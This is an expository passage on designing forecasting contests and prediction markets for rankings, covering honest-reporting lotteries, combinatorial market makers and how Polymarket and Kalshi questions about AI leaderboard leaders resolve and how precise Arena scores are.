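The actual results fit this pattern. Teams whose share of long positions was below the median were about ten times as likely to reach the top ten. They took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the whole contest, and were also overrepresented at the bottom. These results do not show that the teams were playing for rank, because a team that expected prices to fall would have made the same choices.

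At least one team adjusted its risk to improve its rank. In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024), Staněk explains that attempts to turn good rank forecasts into good investments had failed. Staněk then took more or less risk depending on the current standings, came sixth in the investment contest and won the combined ranking.

### Bracket pools

The advantage of choosing a different forecast from other entrants is clearest in a bracket pool, where entrants predict the winner of every game in a knockout tournament. A similar pool for the running example might divide a prize among everyone who submits the exact final order, and pay nothing if nobody does. If four other entrants have chosen ABC, the most probable order, joining them gives an expected share of 0.28/5 = 0.056 of the prize. If nobody else has chosen CBA or CAB, their expected shares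 equal their probabilities, 0.27 and 0.09, so both are better entries than ABC.

The best strategy also depends on how many entries a person may submit. Brill and colleagues studied this with a simplified bracket of 63 independent yes-or-no results, whose probabilities everyone knows. Someone with one entry gets the highest expected score by picking every favourite. Someone with many entries should vary them, adding upsets until they are as frequent as in the real results. A player trying to beat 100 rival entries should include more upsets when the rivals do, because the best of the rivals' varied entries is likely to score well.

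Their measure of winning counts a tie for first place as a success, so it doesn't penalise copying a popular entry. In a pool that splits the prize, an entrant who copies a popular entry has to share any winnings with more people, which makes unpopular picks more attractive than this analysis suggests. In either case, an organiser cannot infer the entrants' beliefs from the most popular entry.

### Luck and skill

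Even if everyone reports honestly, the winner may not be the best forecaster. Staněk found no evidence that teams in M6's investment contest differed in expected risk-adjusted return (p = 0.926). They may still have differed in skill, since a year is a short period for judging investors. In the simulation, the team with nearly double the market's risk-adjusted return reached the top ten only 15% of the time.

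MacKay works out how many yes-or-no questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose each event has a true probability of 0.5, and a perfect forecaster competes with one whose reports are always ten percentage points off. The error worsens the score by 0.01 per question on average (counting one squared difference per question), but luck moves the gap between the two scores by about 0.1 each time. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and about a 2% chance after 400.

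The more forecasters enter a contest, the more likely it is that one of them beats the best forecaster by luck. If a forecaster who always gives the true probability competes against 20 others, each off by ten percentage points in a random direction on every question, the accurate forecaster wins a 100-question contest only about 3% of the time. With 400 questions, that rises to 63%.

MacKay suggests that the winner of a contest of about 100 questions is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin in average score is more than 0.02. In York's 2010 tournament, the margin was 0.002 over 64 matches.

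Rankings resolve slowly, so contests on them will usually have few results. A leaderboard question asked once a month gives 12 a year. If the running belief is correct every month and the log score covers the whole ordering, a forecaster who gives every ordering equal probability will still finish the year ahead about 8% of the time. If the score covers only first place, the figure is about 35%. Both figures are for a single rival and assume independent months. Successive rankings of the same laboratories tend to be alike, so a real year contains less information than 12 independent results would.

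### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that chooses its winner without randomness can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Because the number of possible outcomes is limited, many different reports must lead to the same result, just as every report below 100% won the same 0.30 in the first example. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, instead chooses the winner by a lottery with carefully set odds. For one question with n forecasters, it works as follows.

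1. Give each forecaster points between 0 and 1 from a proper score, with more points for a better forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the points can be 1 − (p − x)², where p is the report and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
2. Subtract the average points of the other forecasters.
3. Divide the result by n and add 1/n. This is the forecaster's chance of winning.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

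A forecaster's report cannot change the other forecasters' points, so the forecaster's expected chance of winning rises linearly with their own expected points. An honest report therefore maximises both.

In the first example, where four forecasters report 100%, the fifth wins with probability 0.218 by reporting 70%, 0.200 by reporting 100% and 0.120 by reporting 0%. Raising an honest report from 70% to 71% when everyone else reports 70% also no longer helps, since it lowers the chance of winning to very slightly below 0.20.

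When there are several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them and holds one draw. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the questions are related. The method also works for orderings, using 1 minus half the Brier score as the points. It cannot use the log score because that score's loss has no upper limit.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. If there are two forecasters and the running belief is correct, the one who reports it beats the one who calls all six orderings equally likely only 51.4% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two people and one yes-or-no question, no other method that rewards honest reporting and meets some mild conditions picks the more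 accurate forecaster more often.

Their second method, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But the lotteries add a lot of noise. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, it would take about 5,100 independent rankings to distinguish the running belief from equal probabilities by counting lottery wins, compared with 27 using the Brier score directly.

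### How many questions an honest contest needs

With 100 forecasters, the original guarantee for I-ELF requires 17.6 million independent yes-or-no questions to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best. That margin is loose, because a forecaster who misses every true probability by 0.3 is only 0.09 worse than a perfect one. Frongillo and colleagues describe the requirement as on the order of a million questions, leaving out the constants.

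Frongillo and colleagues used a tighter proof to reduce the number of questions required, and showed that it must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. To see why, suppose one forecaster is perfect and the other 99 are always certain of the wrong answer. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has a chance just under 1%. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster will have two wins on average, but at least one of the others will probably have four or more.

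They then proposed a method that needs fewer questions if the organiser accepts reports that are only nearly honest. It draws a single winner, with each forecaster's chance proportional to

e^(η × total points),

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a small number that the organiser chooses. A small change in one report then changes the chance of winning only smoothly and almost in a straight line, so it pays to stay close to the truth. For the accuracy target above, η is 0.0025, and no sensible report is more than one percentage point from the forecaster's belief. With η this small, a lead of 100 points multiplies a forecaster's odds against a rival by only 1.28, which is why the method still needs a long contest.

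The table gives the number of questions that guarantees the same accuracy under each method. The real requirement may be lower.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery for each question (I-ELF) | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| One draw with exponential weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| Highest total wins, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 1,980 |

The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. Leaderboard contests are far smaller, and splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't help much. Ten competitors form 45 pairs, but the guarantees assume independent questions, and the answers for these pairs depend on one another.

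*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that asking the questions one after another eases this problem, because forecasters can take earlier results into account in their next forecast. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extended I-ELF to forecasts made round by round. In their version, an honest report gives a forecaster the best chance of selection in every later round, so nobody gains from a late gamble. The guarantee still requires forecasters to treat the rounds as independent.

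### Choosing a remedy

The most direct remedy is to drop the single prize and pay everyone according to their score. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. ELF borrows this idea. In the first example, with a stake of $100 per point, the fifth forecaster expects to gain $9 by reporting 70% and nothing by joining the four who report 100%. The payments add up to zero, so some forecasters lose money unless the organiser adds a subsidy.

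Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers still prefer one large prize because it attracts more publicity than many small payments, costs less to administer and can be legally simpler. A bonus for passing a threshold is not a good compromise because, as MacKay points out, it distorts reports in the same way as a prize.

Paying by score works only if the score is proper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example with a Brier score weighted by participation rate, where lower is better. Pushing honest probabilities towards 0% or 100% improved the expected score from 0.193 to 0.182. Under a proper version of the score, the same change worsened it from 0.154 to 0.160.

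Hiding the standings removes the information that leaders use to hedge and followers use to gamble. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less of the leaderboard, and MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first result. Neither change would help in the example with five forecasters, which has only one question and no standings. Collecting all forecasts in advance also prevents forecasters from using new information, which is a serious loss on leaderboards where new models appear every few weeks.

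In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no meaningful competition that has used the lottery or the exponential-weights method. They attribute this partly to organisers not wanting chance to decide the winner. Their alternative has no random draw. It finds the combination of the other forecasters' reports that best fits the results, and scores each forecaster by the distance from that combination. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, someone who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined estimate of 4%. On real forecasting data, this score predicted performance on new questions better than the usual score did.

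But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that honest reporting is a forecaster's best strategy under their rule. The rule could penalise a forecaster who knows something nobody else does, such as that laboratory A's training run has failed. With only a dozen resolved rankings, there is little evidence for deciding whose reports to include in the combination.

| Remedy | Is honesty the best policy? | Main drawback |
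|---|---|---|
| Pay in proportion to a proper score | yes | many payments, no single winner |
| More questions, highest total wins | only in fairly even contests | rankings resolve slowly |
| One lottery over all questions | yes | the best forecaster usually loses |
| A lottery for each question | yes, if questions are independent | needs a very long contest |
| One draw with exponential weights | nearly | needs a long contest |
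| Hidden standings | not by itself | forecasters get no feedback |
| Score against the best combined forecast | not proven | may penalise unique knowledge |

For a contest with about a dozen rankings a year, paying in proportion to a proper score is the best choice, because it rewards honest forecasts however few questions there are. If the organiser must award a single prize, one lottery over all the questions also rewards honesty, provided that nobody treats the winner as the best forecaster. To find the best forecaster, the organiser can compare the same people's average scores over several years, without attaching a prize to first place.

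## Markets in which traders bet on parts of an order

Paying every forecaster by a proper score gets more expensive as more people take part. To avoid this, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a market that pays forecasters only for improving on the previous forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time and, once the result is known, receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. When these payments are added up, the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the organiser's total cost depends only on the scores of the first and last forecasts, however many people took part.

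### The logarithmic market maker

With the log score, this scheme works as a market. The organiser runs an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. Each ordering has a contract that pays $1 if that ordering occurs. If traders hold q shares of an ordering, its weight is e^(q/b), where b is a number that the organiser chooses. The program then uses two formulas:

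cost function C = b × ln(sum of the weights of all orderings)

price of an ordering = its weight / (sum of the weights of all orderings).

A trader pays the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The prices always add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The larger b is, the more shares it takes to move a price.

A bet on part of the order is a bundle of these contracts. One share of "A finishes first" consists of one share of ABC and one share of ACB. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same construction for bets such as "A or B".

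Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. All six weights are 1, each ordering costs 0.167, and "A finishes first" costs 0.333. A trader who thinks A's chance is 0.40 buys shares until the price reaches 0.40, which takes 28.77 shares. The weights of ABC and ACB rise to 4/3, and the sum of the weights rises from 6 to 6.667. The trader pays 100 × ln(6.667/6) = $10.54. If A wins, the shares pay $28.77, for a profit of $18.23. This profit equals 100 × ln(0.40/0.333), or 100 times the improvement in the log score.

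A second trader, who holds the running belief, then moves all six prices to that belief.

| Ordering | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price after first trade | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Price after second trade | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| First trader's profit | $18 | $18 | −$11 | −$11 | −$11 | −$11 |
| Second trader's profit | $34 | −$51 | −$201 | $38 | −$51 | $59 |

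If the second trader's belief is correct, the trade has an expected profit of about $19.

The first trade also moved the prices of related bets. For example, the price of "A finishes ahead of B" rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Racetracks, by contrast, manage bets on a horse to win separately from bets on the same horse to finish in the top two (Chen and Pennock, 2010, *Designing Markets for Prediction*).

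If all orderings start at the same price, the organiser can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of orderings. When b is 100, this maximum is $179 for three laboratories and $1,510 for ten.

The logarithmic rule also lets people bet only on what they know. Suppose that, after the first trade, someone has no view on A's chance of winning but thinks B is 70% likely to come second if A wins. They can buy ABC and sell ACB until the prices are 0.28 and 0.12. A's chance of winning stays at 0.40, and the other four orderings keep their prices. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule keeps the probability of the condition fixed in this way.

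Traders who trade only once maximize their expected profit by moving prices to their true beliefs. Those who can trade again later may do better by misleading others and then profiting from their mistakes. Budgets also matter, since the second trader above could lose $201. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule for several outcomes always leads traders with limited budgets to move prices straight towards their beliefs.

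### What traders may bet on

A market with one contract for each possible order of ten competitors would need 3,628,800 contracts, and a trader betting that A finishes ahead of B would have to buy more than 1.8 million of them. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) add in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. Researchers have therefore proposed betting languages, which limit traders to a few natural kinds of bet.

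An organiser who does not want to run a market maker can act as an auctioneer, who collects bets and accepts only combinations on which the auctioneer cannot lose money. *Betting on Permutations* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with three competitors, here called A, B and C. One trader offers $0.70 for a contract that pays $1 if B finishes first or second, and another offers $0.70 for one that pays $1 if B finishes third. Exactly one contract will pay out, so an auctioneer who accepts both bets collects $1.40, pays out $1 and keeps $0.40.

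A subset bet names one competitor and several positions, such as "A finishes in the top two", or one position and several competitors, such as "B or C finishes first". To check whether a set of accepted bets is safe, the auctioneer has to find the final order with the largest payout. This is the footrule's assignment problem, which is easy to solve, so the auctioneer can also find the best set of bets quickly if it may fill bets partially.

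All-or-nothing bets are much harder to handle. *Permutation Betting Markets* (Ghodsi, Mahini and colleagues, 2008) proves that even deciding whether the auctioneer can make a riskless profit is NP-hard, and that it stays NP-hard when every bet is about first place. The problem becomes easy again if each bet names one competitor and one position.

A pair bet is a bet that one competitor will finish ahead of another. Suppose three traders each offer $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if correct, and their bets form a cycle: A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The auctioneer collects $2.10 and pays at most $2, because no order satisfies all three. A computer can quickly find the most profitable cycle. But Chen and colleagues give an example of nine bets among six competitors in which accepting only the bets in any one cycle could lose money, while accepting all nine guarantees a profit of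 $0.44.

Finding the best set of pair bets is NP-hard, whether or not the auctioneer can fill bets partially. The largest payout comes from the order that agrees with the most bets, which is the Kemeny order of the bets.

Agrawal, Wang and Ye (2008) proposed proportional betting in *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations*. A trader names any set of competitor-position pairs and receives $1 for each correct pair. A bet on "A first" and "B second" pays $2 if the order is ABC and $1 if it is ACB or CBA. Under the running belief, its fair price is $0.40 + $0.55 = $0.95, which can be calculated from only two cells of the rank table.

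If the same bet paid a fixed $1 when at least one pair was correct, its fair price would be 0.40 + 0.55 − 0.28 = $0.67. The 0.28 is the probability of ABC, which the rank table does not give. Agrawal and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of bets with a fixed payout is NP-hard even if every bet names only two pairs.

With proportional payouts, the auctioneer can quickly compute one price for each competitor-position pair, which makes 100 prices for ten competitors. A trader's bid succeeds if it is above the total price of the pairs it covers. The prices always form a valid rank table. Traders learn whether their bids succeeded only after the market closes, but an extended version of the method decides on each bid as it arrives.

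| Bets allowed | Best riskless set of bets | Exact logarithmic prices | What the prices describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One competitor, one position | quick | #P-hard | rank table |
| Subset | quick if partial filling is allowed, otherwise NP-hard | #P-hard | rank table |
| Proportional | quick if partial filling is allowed | #P-hard | rank table |
| Pair | NP-hard | #P-hard | pairwise probabilities |

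### Why exact prices are hard to compute

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, prove that exact pricing with the logarithmic rule is #P-hard, even if each bet must be on one competitor finishing in one position. This means that a fast method for exact pricing would give a fast method for every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, rather than whether one exists.

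The proof starts from the cost function. If traders hold q shares of "A finishes second", the pair of A and second place has weight e^(q/b). These weights form a table with a row for each position and a column for each competitor. An ordering uses one cell in each row and each column, and its weight is the product of those cells. The sum of the weights of all orderings is the permanent of the table, and the cost function is b times the logarithm of the permanent.

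If every cell is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the orderings that use only cells containing a 1. Counting them is #P-hard. A weight cannot be 0, so the proof replaces each 0 with N = n! + 1 and each 1 with N + 1.

With three laboratories, these numbers are 7 and 8. One can count the orderings in which A does not finish first by putting 7 in the cell for A finishing first and 8 in the other eight cells. The two orderings with A first each have weight 7 × 8 × 8 = 448, and the other four each have weight 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. The permanent is 2,944, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and 4 is the correct count. This works because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and the count can never be larger than n!, which is 6 here.

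Anyone who could compute the cost function quickly could therefore solve the counting problem quickly for any number of competitors. Computing prices quickly would also be enough, because each price contains the ratio of a smaller table's permanent to the full table's, and multiplying a chain of these ratios recovers the permanent.

The proof for pair bets uses a different counting problem, counting the complete orderings that agree with a given partial order. Suppose traders buy enough shares of "A ahead of B" and "A ahead of C" to give each bet a weight of 3! = 6. The weights of the six orderings are then 36, 36, 6, 6, 1 and 1, which add up to 86. Dividing by 36 and rounding down gives 2, the number of orderings with A ahead of both B and C.

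These results apply to exact prices for long lists. With ten competitors, a computer can add up all 3.6 million weights. For larger fields, Chen and Pennock recommend estimating prices by sampling, as Yahoo's Predictalot market did. But Hanson (2003) warns in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that errors in calculating probabilities can turn the market maker into a "money pump" for traders who spot them. For pair bets, Abernethy and colleagues designed a fast market maker by relaxing the condition that nobody can ever make a riskless profit.

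### From position prices to a full distribution

The running belief's rank table is compatible with any probability of ABC from 0.19 to 0.30. Among the distributions that fit a table, Agrawal and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the table allows. In that distribution, each ordering's probability is the product of the weights for its competitor-position pairs, so n² weights determine all n! probabilities.

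| Ordering | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running belief | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.246 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.186 | 0.056 | 0.304 |

If the belief is correct, the recovered distribution has an expected log score of 1.627, close to the 1.592 for the belief itself and much better than the 1.771 for the best Plackett-Luce forecast. But the recovered distribution gives B a 0.486 chance of finishing ahead of C, while the forecaster puts that chance at 0.52.

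The method assumes that traders know nothing about the order beyond what the position prices express. In the running example, traders know more, and the method discards that extra information. Agrawal and colleagues also justify the method statistically by showing that if traders' beliefs come from a family of distributions with this product form, and the prices are averages of observations drawn from them, the maximum-entropy weights are the maximum-likelihood estimates. Computing the weights exactly is #P-hard, again because of the permanent. Their approximation algorithm takes longer as the smallest price in the table gets closer to zero.

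### Keeping separate position markets consistent

An organiser could avoid hard calculations by running a separate market for each position. Each market's prices are then one row of a rank table. The market maker in each market keeps the prices in its row adding up to 1, but nothing makes the columns add up to 1.

Suppose the prices match the running belief until good news about A arrives. Traders raise the price of A finishing first from 0.40 to 0.50, but nobody updates the other two markets.

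| Market | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Second place | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Third place | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | |

A must finish first, second or third, so a trader who sells one share of A in each market collects $1.10 and pays out $1. Buying one share of B in each market costs $0.96, buying one share of C in each costs $0.94, and either set pays $1. Trades like these, which make money whatever happens, are called arbitrage.

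The profit is limited because each trade moves the prices. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) shows that inconsistent prices always allow arbitrage, and gives a formula for the largest guaranteed profit. If each of the three markets uses the logarithmic rule with b = 100, that profit is about $0.85. The organiser pays it to a trader who has made the prices consistent but added no information about the laboratories.

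Chen and colleagues (2008) prevent such inconsistencies by rescaling the rows and columns in turn after each trade until each row and column adds up to 1. In this example, A's prices for first, second and third place become 0.46, 0.09 and 0.45. The method's worst-case loss approaches b × n ln n, the same as for separate markets. For ten competitors and b = 100, that is $2,303, compared with $1,510 for a single market over all orderings. The prices also differ from the single market's. The purchase that earlier raised "A finishes first" from 0.333 to 0.40 would raise it only to 0.377.

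Ghodsi and colleagues prove that, for bets on one competitor finishing in one position, an auctioneer can make a riskless profit if and only if the bids for one competitor in different positions, or for different competitors in one position, add up to more than $1.

Checking that every row and column adds up to 1 is no longer enough when traders can bet on pairs as well as positions. Suppose the position prices match the running belief, and so pass this check, while "B ahead of C" costs $0.60. A trader can sell that bet and buy "B first" for $0.24 and "C third" for $0.30. If B finishes ahead of C, the trader owes $1, but at least one of the two purchases pays $1. The trader therefore keeps at least $0.06 whatever the final order.

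Kroer and colleagues use integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems with whole-number choices, to find inconsistencies of every kind. They tested it on about 88,000 trades from Yahoo's market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes. Where the full calculation was fast enough, it produced prices that forecast more accurately than those from an earlier method that removed only some of the arbitrage.

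## Forecasting who leads an AI leaderboard

Polymarket and Kalshi sell a separate yes-or-no contract for each company and each question, rather than running a single market over whole orderings. 方 (2026), in *美國預測市場雙雄 Kalshi、Polymarket 爭霸*, puts their combined share of event trading at about 97%. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. As of June 2026, Kalshi had handled about $33 billion of trades and Polymarket about $14.5 billion.

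Very little of that money is on AI rankings. Polymarket Explorer lists 89 traders and about $10,000 of trading on the year-end question, so the price may reflect the views of a few people.

### The questions and their rules

| Question | Board | Moment that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: best model at the end of 2026 | Arena text, style control off | noon Eastern time, December 31 |
| Polymarket: second-best or third-best model at the end of a period | Arena text, style control off | noon Eastern time on the last day |
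| Polymarket: first place at any time in 2026 | Arena text, overall | any time up to 11:59 p.m., December 31 |
| Kalshi: best coding model | LiveBench coding average | 10 a.m. Eastern time, December 31 |

Polymarket has changed how it breaks ties. Under the November 2025 terms, copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, the company with the highest Arena score wins, and ties are broken by alphabetical order of company name. The 2026 terms use the leaderboard's rank and the unrounded score before alphabetical order.

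The change matters because Arena displays scores as whole numbers. If Anthropic and Google had equally strong models, and the measured gap between them had a standard error of five points, their displayed scores would match about 8% of the time. Breaking those ties alphabetically would give Anthropic a 0.54 probability of winning. Using unrounded scores removes almost all of that advantage. Such ties do happen near the top. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had displayed scores of 1,512, and Arena placed Neon third.

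Polymarket's main questions use the leaderboard with style control off, which can also affect the result. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced style control to separate what an answer says from how it looks. It adjusts for the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items, so a model that writes long, heavily formatted answers may rank higher with the control off. Arena's default view has the control on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* records a second market from 2025 that used this default view at the same minute as the main one. The two markets could have had different winners, so anyone forecasting the main questions needs the rankings with style control off.

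Rankings can differ even more on other boards, so "the best AI model" depends on what the named board measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index on October 28, with a score of 59. Carbon also scored 59 on the company's index for coding agents, but came second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 62.

### Questions about second place and about any time

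Under its 2025 wording, Accrue's question *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* resolves to the company that owns the model with the second-highest score, even if that company also owns the top model. If later questions keep this wording, one company could win all three places. Google held the top three places on Arena's default board of November 22.

A company's prices for first, second and third place can then reasonably add up to more than $1. Selling one share for each place was a safe arbitrage at such prices in the three-laboratory example, but now the trader might have to pay out $3 if the company took all three places. The three prices now add up to the expected number of top-three places that the company will hold. An organiser who wants an ordering of companies has to count each company only once.

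In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, a company wins if it leads at any moment during the period. Several companies can win, so the prices need not add up to 100%. In one undated snapshot, Google was at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%, and the prices for all 14 listed companies added up to 250%. If those prices are read as probabilities, traders expected two or three of the companies to lead at some point.

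That reading overstates the long shots' chances. Eight companies priced at 10% or less contributed 71 of the 250 percentage points. Nobody had traded the Alibaba contract, which still showed 9%, and only $82 had changed hands on Z.ai at 11%. In such a market, the displayed price may be just the midpoint between two offers that nobody has accepted.

A company that leads at noon on December 31 has also led at some time in 2026. So if the two questions use the same version of the board, the price for leading at some time in 2026 should never be lower than the price for leading at noon on December 31.

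### Companies without a contract

A company that Kalshi has no contract on could win its coding question. 商傳媒 reported that in August a model from Abacus.AI was fifth on LiveBench's coding table with 82.47 points, about three and a half behind the leader. Kalshi had no contract on Abacus.AI, which had built the model by further training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Any company can do the same with the next strong open model.

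Polymarket includes placeholder contracts for companies that may be added later. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* lists several in the year-end group, such as "Company B" and "Company D", each at 50 cents with no trades. These prices aren't forecasts, so anyone who collects the group's prices automatically has to remove them.

Real prices also need adjusting. Robinhood's *Which AI company will have the best coding model on Jan 1* shows an equivalent LiveBench contract for January 1, 2026, at 72 cents for OpenAI, 26 for Anthropic and 6 for Google. Buying all three costs $1.04 and pays at most $1. Dividing each price by 1.04 gives probabilities of 69%, 25% and 6%, but this assumes that no other company can win. A forecaster should first set aside some probability for other companies, then divide the rest among these three in proportion to their prices.

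A question's wording can cause disputes even when the event seems simple. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform before the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, and the dispute went to a vote. The leaderboard questions avoid most of this ambiguity by specifying a table, a column and a minute, but changes in how Arena calculates the table, such as the corrections it made in May, can still affect them.

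### How precise the measurement is

Arena publishes each model's score with a margin of error and the range of ranks consistent with the margins. The table shows the seven leading models on Arena's default board in mid-November and their positions on November 22.

| Model | Mid-November score | Places left open | Place on November 22 | Score on November 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1527 |
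| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1520 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 1512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 3 to 10 | 5 | 1507 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 4 | 3 to 10 | 6 | 1504 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 ± 3 | 3 to 11 | 7 | 1503 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1502 ± 5 | 3 to 14 | 9 | 1502 |

The differences are small in practice. Arena's scores follow the Elo scale, on which a model with a lead of d points has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of winning a vote against the other model. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon on November 22 means that voters would prefer Carbon about 51% of the time. A difference of that size would reach twice its standard error after roughly 9,900 direct votes between the two models.

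The same margins can leave a forecaster unsure which model is best but nearly certain which company owns it. If we treat them as independent 95% intervals, the mid-November gap of four points between Carbon and Argon has a standard error of 5.7, and the chance that Carbon is really stronger is about 76%. But Google owns both models, so to forecast which company leads, we compare Carbon with Muse Wonder. The chance that Carbon is the stronger of those two is about 99%.

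Below the top two models, Carbon and Argon, the order is mostly unsettled. Two scores are clearly different if the gap between them is larger than the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error. By this test, about 27 of the 45 pairs in the mid-November top ten are clearly different, and 16 of those involve Carbon or Argon. Among the other eight models, only 11 of 28 pairs are clearly different.

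### Whether close ranks reflect a real difference

Benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks can separate the leaders even less clearly. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Two of the top systems solve 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two.

Huang accepted that one system was better than another only if the difference was at least two percentage points and its 95% interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the tasks, excluded zero. Huang also checked whether the conclusion changed when each software project counted equally, since a system may lead only because the benchmark contains many problems from a project that suits it. Of the 45 pairs, five passed every check, one depended on how the projects were weighted, and 39 lacked enough evidence.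 A stricter interval, designed to hold for all 45 comparisons at once, separated none of the pairs.

"Not enough evidence" doesn't mean the systems are equally good. Some of the 39 gaps may be real, and some may be too small to pass the two-point rule even with unlimited data. Huang chose the two-point margin as a convention, and a company that values one extra solved problem in a hundred could choose a smaller one.

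The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of tasks. On AgentRewardBench, another benchmark in Huang's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts did the judging, but GPT-4o came first when a small language model did.

This makes a complete ordering less useful to a forecaster. A score such as Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, so on a leaderboard like SWE-bench's, most of the score would depend on pairs whose order is uncertain even after the results are in. An organiser can reduce the problem by treating unresolved pairs as ties or by asking only about groups of places. Neither helps with a market on first place, which has to pay someone even when the top two are indistinguishable.

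### How well present ranks predict later ones

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares the public ranking in a contest with a ranking on hidden tests. In the contest, 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams for planning, and −0.13 among 13 teams for carrying out tasks.

The second result is weak evidence, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. In the planning part, the teams' average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden tests than on the public ones. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many of them tied in the public ranking.

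These correlations measure how well a ranking carries over to new tests on the same day, but a leaderboard forecaster needs to know how well it carries over to a later date. Rankings change over time mainly because new models are released. For example, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Arena's text board on September 27 with 1509 points. Four days later, Gemini 4 Argon overtook it with 1525. Carbon followed at the end of October with 1528.

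By November 22, Opus 5.5 was fifth, although its score had fallen by only two points. Four newer models, three from Google and one from Meta, had entered above it. The seven models in the table kept the same order between mid-November and November 22, and the only changes to the list were the arrivals of Neon in third place and Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth.

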